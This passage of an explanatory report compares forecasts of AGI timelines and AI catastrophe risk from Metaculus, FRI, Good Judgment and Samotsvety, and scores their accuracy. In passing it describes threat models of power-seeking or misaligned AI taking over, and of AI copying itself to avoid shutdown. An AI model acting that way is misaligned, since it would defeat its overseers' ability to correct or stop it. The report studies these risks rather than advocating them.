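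| Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 1,800 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

Professional forecasters went through a similar cycle. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked researchers who had published at least two precise dates. Several moved their dates later during 2025, as the Metaculus crowd did, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch sees this as a warning, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next update should have made it already.

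### How far to trust the crowd

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and a small active group can move a median. Between December 2024 and February 2025, only 62 people joined the general AI question, but its median moved 21 months earlier. Existing users may have changed their minds, but because recent forecasts count for more, the median also partly reflects who happened to log in.

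Self-selection also makes forecasts from different questions hard to combine. About 1,800 people had answered the weakly general question when its median was September 2027. Only 357 had answered another Metaculus question, on how long superintelligent AI would take to follow, and their median was 28.1 months. Adding that interval to the first date gives January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and the definitions differ, but a person forecasting all three at once would be unlikely to put superintelligence before general AI.

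The criteria have drawn complaints from both sides. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. That objection was reasonable, since by the second half of 2026 AI had been solving open mathematical problems and the question had still not resolved. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also awkward for models trained on much of the internet. The question now depends on whether anyone will build and test a system to meet an unusual list of criteria.

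The General AI question attracts the opposite complaint, that its criteria are too weak. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question won't be what the market's creator would call AGI. Very few people traded, and they staked very little play money, so the percentage means little. The complaint is still reasonable, because a system could pass all four tests without being able to do most jobs. Some users may also be forecasting when "real" AGI will arrive, and Metaculus can't separate their forecasts from those of users who read the criteria closely.

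On Metaculus, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If that happens, nobody will be left to collect points, so a user who cares only about points should answer as close to zero as possible. The incentive is weak, though, because someone who believes the chance is 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0 if humanity survives, which hardly matters to anyone who isn't competing for a high ranking. The site can also show forecasts below 1%, since users gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will come before AGI. The incentive may have lowered the extinction forecast somewhat, but we can't infer from it what the forecast would otherwise have been.

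Metaculus users expect AGI to cause severe disruption short of extinction. Their median forecasts are that five years after it arrives, 39.7% of the US population will be employed, compared with roughly 60% today, and the world economy will be growing at 7.4% a year. Only 28 people answered the employment question and 35 the growth question, so these are the views of a small group more than of a crowd. Users' forecasts do not necessarily reflect the personal views of Deger Turan or Gaia Dempsey, who have run the site as chief executives.

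### AI forecasters against people

FRI's ForecastBench and its Metaculus counterpart, FutureEval, both use questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Such exposure was a flaw in many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

In FutureEval, Metaculus staff write questions for bots that ask for probabilities, numbers or a choice among several options. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answers some of the same questions, and Metaculus compares them with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but only −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, which is for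 practical purposes a tie. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, scoring −12.08.

ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The next update, FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. FRI announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before that central date. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in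 a test against the superforecasters. According to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the results fit a tie better than an AI win.

Metaculus had projected parity later, for about June 2027. The dates differ partly because that projection is for ordinary models given a single prompt, not for the specialised bots that win tournaments. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold, the software that leads a model through research and checking, helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Subtracting nine months from June 2027 gives September 2026, close to when the best bots drew level with the Pros.

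Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that FRI compares ever-improving AI with superforecasters who took part once, in 2024. FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it can't adjust for what those superforecasters would say with today's tools and information. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another weakness. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August 2026 clearly beat that price. A forecaster can therefore do well on the market questions, which are half the benchmark, by copying the price.

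The FutureEval tie is harder to dismiss, because the Pros answered new questions in the same season as the bots. It is also consistent with results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to de Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies. FRI planned to run a new round with superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which would replace the two-year-old human scores that Good Judgment objects to.

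## Forecasts from chosen panels, and how they have scored: FRI, Good Judgment and Samotsvety

FRI, Good Judgment and Samotsvety choose forecasters who know a subject or have been accurate before, whereas Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. In a typical study, the organisers pay a panel, collect the members' probabilities, have them exchange reasons, and then collect their probabilities again. The published figure is normally the median. Organisers can get a panel to spend days on a question about 2100, which few website users would do, but their choice of members partly determines the forecast.

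### The tournament of 2022

FRI's best-known forecasts come from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Over four months, they forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's summary. FRI rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate.

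The AI medians below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), except the AGI median, which comes from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% | 3% |
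| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 2.13% | 12% |
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2030 that AGI exists? | 1% | 9% |
| When will AI first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | 2035 | 2030 |

Experts gave higher odds than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was widest for AI. Neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk, and one participant later wrote that there had been barely any debate, at least in his subgroup. FRI ran a second study partly to test that suspicion.

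### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 AI "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" forecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of how much forecasters in general disagree. The study is more useful for seeing whether the gap closed after they talked.

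The discussions mostly failed to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held fortnightly calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. (FRI counted extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion for a million years.) Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

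Because that definition is extreme, FRI also asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the medians drops from about 170 to 32, so disagreement over whether a few people would survive explains part of the gap, but most of it remains.

The discussions ruled out some other explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics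 thought that AI would less often develop goals that lead to extinction, that killing everyone would stay difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

This gap reflected a disagreement about evidence. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40% for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. One participant said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

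FRI and the participants also proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two sides will therefore still disagree in 2030 unless something much more dramatic happens.

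### The monthly expert panel

FRI's main project now is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. It launched in November 2025 with 339 experts. FRI is surveying them every month for three years, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are a broader group than those in the tournament. The 277 who answered FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) included 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

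According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour. If most of the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median forecast for the year this happens is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

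These years are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI never happens. The experts gave a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 if it happens at all, and a 75% chance by 2065, which work out to 40% and 60% overall. The date by which they think AGI is as likely as not therefore falls somewhere in the late 2050s, if the medians are treated as one person's forecasts. The panel's opinion of what counts as AGI could also change. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had already had to revise its report on LEAP's launch after readers found a mistake involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement.

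In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but on LEAP they now expect slightly faster progress. Their median forecast is that AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Over the previous nine months, both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

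The risk forecasts came a month later, in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). FRI asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and had panellists answer separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

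| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for much the same event without assuming rapid progress. The difference is probably due to who counted as an expert, since the tournament's sample included specialists in existential risk, while LEAP has many economists and policy researchers. It is less likely that experts became less worried, because AI improved enormously between the two forecasts.

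The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of a smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which was about benefits. The forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

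### Good Judgment on power-seeking AI

The review that Good Judgment did for Open Philanthropy examined an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked there. Carlsmith split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compares his own probabilities with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023:

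| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build AI that plans and understands power well enough to seek it | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to nearly all of humanity losing power permanently | 40% | 5% |
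| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's numbers multiply to about 5%. The superforecasters' multiply to 0.2%, but Good Judgment reported their overall probability as 1%. The two figures can legitimately differ because the median overall forecast needn't equal the product of the median forecasts for its parts, but the gap is a reason not to treat the 1% as precise. The same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200.

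The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42% for them and 21% for him. They put the last three together at 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their total was lower because they thought society would bring a dangerous system under control, and many of them didn't think a permanent loss of human power was necessarily an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that last question largely ethical, and sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on ethics. He moved a little towards their view, but didn't find the written reviews persuasive.

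Under Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's more recent writing on AI has mostly been about AI as a forecaster. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes FRI's summary of a LEAP survey about when AI would beat superforecasters, and repeats the company's position that superforecasters working with AI are the best option.

### Samotsvety's old forecasts, and Eli Lifland

Samotsvety was far more worried. In September 2022 its forecasters gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. They gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In the January 2023 update that Epoch requested, their median date for AGI was in the early 2040s. The team hasn't kept these forecasts up to date.

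A takeover needn't kill anyone, so the 25% isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38% for extinction or 2.13% for catastrophe. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* still thought the gap was large enough to show real disagreement, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and had more technical knowledge. Half of Samotsvety's listed members are also superforecasters, so people with good records in forecasting tournaments evidently don't all give low estimates of AI risk.

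Lifland went on to co-write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within a few years. It describes what its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so its dates are not Lifland's median forecast. In 2026, the project estimated that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Because the scenario came from one former member and his colleagues, its accuracy isn't part of Samotsvety's record.

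### How the forecasts have scored

By the time FRI scored the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. FRI reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Because it happened, their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. The other three AI questions in the table are about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a broad exam) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Each probability is the one the group gave to the result AI achieved.

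| Question | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, scored far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because a single surprise about how fast language models would improve was enough to ruin the forecasts on all four.

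Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Forecasters sometimes expected too much change, as they did with green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

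The newer forecasts for AI have done badly too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own as a LEAP panellist. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but the score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

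The largest errors were in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and the AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

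Some forecasters did get the pace of AI progress about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and closer on most of the other benchmarks. Anyone commissioning a panel would still have trouble identifying accurate forecasters in advance.

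Josh Rosenberg of FRI largely agrees with Todd about its panels. He wrote in 2026 that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI's capabilities, which they often underestimated. He wants FRI to be able to tell people which experts to trust, and it is trying to identify the best AI forecasters on LEAP. Philip Tetlock has spoken more generally, saying at the June 2026 panel, according to Harvard Kennedy School, that people often have very limited ability to predict events but are then very confident in the explanations they make up afterwards. He also found it strange to work so hard on human judgement when AI may soon match or pass the best human forecasters. Hatch doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the AI misses.

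### What the misses mean for the extinction estimates

The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance and extinction 0.38%. The best reason to doubt the second number after the first proved wrong is that both could come from the same habit, though the first error doesn't prove the second. The sceptics in the 2023 study relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly, and that assumption failed badly for AI capabilities. Anyone who relied on the superforecasters because they were supposed to be good at judging AI should now rely on them less.

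But most of the disagreement in these studies seems to be about whether people will lose control of advanced AI and fail to recover, rather than about capabilities. Both groups in the 2023 study thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. In the Carlsmith review, raising the superforecasters' median for the first premise from 80% to 100% increases the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. A mathematics contest doesn't test whether people will lose control of AI or whether they could recover.

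The speed of progress matters somewhat. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. This rough calculation applies one panel's ratio to another panel's question, and it probably overcorrects, because the 0.38% already included some chance of rapid progress. A low estimate could therefore still be reasonable despite the missed forecasts of AI capabilities, though it should rise.

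On the 38 resolved questions, FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show whom to trust about 2100 and don't favour the worried experts either. There is little evidence from longer periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that on some kinds of question experts' 25-year forecasts still beat simple historical averages, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts. Nobody has tested 75-year forecasts. If humanity survives until 2100, the groups' scores would barely differ, since forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have Brier scores below 0.001.

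Rosenberg thinks the evidence is less clear on adoption and harm than on capabilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters who did foresee fast progress were much less reliable on politics and culture, which will increasingly decide how AI turns out. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes labour force participation in rich countries and Bostrom's verdict on AGI.
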